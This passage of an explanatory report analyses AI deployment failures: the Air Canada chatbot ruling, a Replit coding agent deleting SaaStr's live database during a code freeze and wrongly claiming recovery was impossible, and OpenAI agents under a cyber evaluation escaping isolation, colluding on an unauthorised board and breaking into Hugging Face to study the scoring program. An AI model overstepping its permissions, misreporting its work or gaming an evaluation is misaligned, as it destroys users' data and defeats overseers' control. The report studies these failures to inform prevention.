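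The case is recorded in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

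The decision probably didn't involve generative AI, although people often cite it as a case that did. According to National Magazine, an airline spokesperson said the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But its reasoning didn't depend on the technology, so a company that puts a language model on its website would have trouble explaining why the model's answers deserve an exception.

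The difference does matter for testing. If the old chatbot gave the same answer every time, an employee with the policy page open could have found the mistake by asking one question. But if a language model gives the wrong answer once in 50 attempts, the employee would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error, and then repeat this for baggage, pets and every other policy.

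Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of any such check. The customer, Moffatt, was the first person known to have noticed the contradiction. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. Three days later an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The wrong answer was therefore available for nearly three months, and perhaps much longer. The decision has no figure for how many other passengers received it.

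This looks most like a hazard nobody had listed. If Air Canada thought it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements, it had little reason to count a wrong statement among its possible losses. But the airline argued this in a legal dispute, so the argument is weak evidence of what its staff believed when they launched the chatbot. They might have listed the hazard and accepted it, or made a mistake in the text.

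The email firm's assistant failed in a similar way when it confirmed the supplier's price rise. The legal questions differ, because Moffatt was a consumer who received false information, while the supplier would be claiming that it had an agreement. Still, the firm would be unwise to rely on the defence that the assistant wrote the email.

### The deletion of SaaStr's database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the company's live production database during a code freeze, when nothing should have changed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days later, confirming the deletion and writing that it "should never be possible". LatestLY reproduced the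 post and the reply.

In his account on SaaStr, Lemkin says that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that it kept making changes he hadn't authorised. The agent had direct access to the production database during development. When a query returned no data, it ran destructive commands on the live records. Lemkin adds that his team had never imagined that the development and production databases were the same.

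Lemkin's eleven warnings show that he had the hazard in mind. He didn't know that a routine development step could reach the live data, so this is also a listed hazard with an unknown trigger, at least from the customer's side. Replit has not published what its own staff had listed or tested. The agent's earlier unauthorised changes were a warning sign, and Lemkin responded to them with more instructions. He had few other options because Replit controlled the agent's permissions.

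Lemkin discovered the deletion himself and soon recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. If he had believed the agent, its mistaken statement could have done more damage than the deletion. The email firm should likewise check the mail server's records after an incident instead of asking the assistant what it sent.

Most of the details come from Lemkin, an angry customer with a large audience. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. Masad's reply confirms the deletion, but not the number of warnings or what prompted the commands.

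Replit began separating development databases from production ones, improved the tools for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. These fixes didn't rely on making the agent better at following instructions. Replit now says in its documentation that a published application gets its own production database. For some older projects, however, users have to turn this on when publishing, and those who don't realize the two databases could be the same might not look for the setting.

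### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. An attacker broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents had been undergoing an evaluation of their ability to carry out cyber attacks.

OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. According to METR, OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. This judgement is less certain than the numbers because the investigators' visit was short and they relied on AI agents.

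OpenAI tried to isolate the agents, which implies that somebody had considered what they might do otherwise, so this too seems to be a listed hazard with an unknown trigger. The evaluation was itself a safety check, and its containment failed, as in the breaches that other developers' models caused during evaluations. A trial with one agent might have missed this fault, since there would have been no other agent for it to exchange messages with.

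It is harder to judge whether there were earlier warnings, because METR's investigation left out incidents during training. The victims were the first to report the break-in, and OpenAI took another four days to connect the attack with its own agents. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

### What would have prevented, limited or revealed each failure

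The table lists the measures that seem most likely to have helped. These selections are judgements made in hindsight, and nobody has tested them by rerunning the events.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Would probably have prevented it | Would only have limited it | Would have revealed it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Overruled warning | Holding back the launch when expert testers were uneasy | A slower rollout | A test for sycophancy |
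| EchoLeak | Listed hazard, unknown trigger | Keeping outside email away from Copilot | Restricting the files Copilot could use | Testing the safeguards as a chain |
| Air Canada | Probably an unlisted hazard | Comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy page | Correcting the answer after the first refund claim | Asking customers why they had expected a refund |
| Replit | Listed hazard, unknown trigger | Separate databases | Reliable backups | Reviewing what the agent could reach |
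| Hugging Face | Listed hazard, unknown trigger | A test environment with no route to the internet | An automatic stop for all agents | Watching the traffic between agents |

In three of the cases, removing a connection or a permission would have prevented the failure without anyone having to predict what the model would do. This supports the earlier argument for designs that limit consequences. But people can easily overlook a connection. Lemkin didn't know that his databases were a single database, and Microsoft had approved an address without blocking what could be reached through it. The email firm can't remove a permission unless it knows that the assistant has it.

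That approach would not have helped with ChatGPT's flattery or Air Canada's wrong answer, because both systems were only writing to a user, which they had permission to do. Somebody had to compare the text with a standard, such as the Model Spec or a page about bereavement fares. The same is true of the confirmed price rise, so the email firm needs both kinds of measure.

Checking parts separately was a weakness in at least three of the cases. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o looked beneficial individually, each of Copilot's safeguards would have stopped a cruder attack, and isolation that might have held for one agent failed with 1,200. Analysts can use hazard analysis methods such as STPA to examine these combinations, but STPA wouldn't necessarily have found the failures. In the Copilot case, an analyst in 2024 would have had to include the approved Microsoft service in their diagram of Copilot,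 and it's not obvious that anyone would have.

The measures that limited the damage deserve more credit than they usually get, because they didn't require anyone to know what would go wrong. OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a working version, and Replit's customer got his data back. The email firm can copy both measures with little effort by keeping the previous system prompt and a backup of its mailboxes. No similar recovery is possible for EchoLeak or for a written acceptance that a supplier already holds. In the case of EchoLeak, this is because nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has read it.

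Earlier detection would have depended mainly on who was looking. Customers or other outsiders noticed all five failures, although OpenAI's own monitoring also picked up the change in GPT-4o. These cases were chosen because they passed internal checks, so they can't show that internal testing is useless. They do suggest giving outsiders an easy way to report what they see, and giving whoever reads the reports the authority to act. Air Canada had the refund claim in November, but the employee who admitted the error didn't answer until February.

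### What a handful of public cases can't show

Publicised failures, like the incident collections, over-represent striking events, so they are a poor sample of all failures. An assistant that gets one summary in 100 wrong, for example, rarely makes the news. This may be why none of the five cases is purely a matter of misjudging how often a failure would happen, although that could easily be the most common kind of surprise in ordinary deployments.

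Case reports can show how a check fails but not how often it succeeds, because prevented failures are never reported. Suppose a company's checks stop 95 bad releases out of 100. The public hears only about the five that got through. It would have heard the same five stories if the company had produced only five bad releases and its checks had stopped none.

Case reports also don't show how many harmless releases a remedy would delay. A rule that any unease among testers blocks a launch would have held back OpenAI's bad update. But if testers felt uneasy about ten updates and only one was as bad as this one, the rule would delay nine harmless updates to stop one harmful one. That may well be worth it, particularly if a delay means a few more days of testing, but OpenAI's accounts describe only the update that went wrong. The email firm could find out how often objections are groundless by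 recording every objection before a release.

Deployers are especially hard to study. They seem to have published no account of a failure in the second half of 2026 as detailed as those OpenAI and METR gave about Hugging Face, and few have a reason to publish one. In the Air Canada case, the airline had offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. If Moffatt had accepted it and dropped the matter, there would have been no hearing or published decision, and the public would probably never have learned what the chatbot had said.
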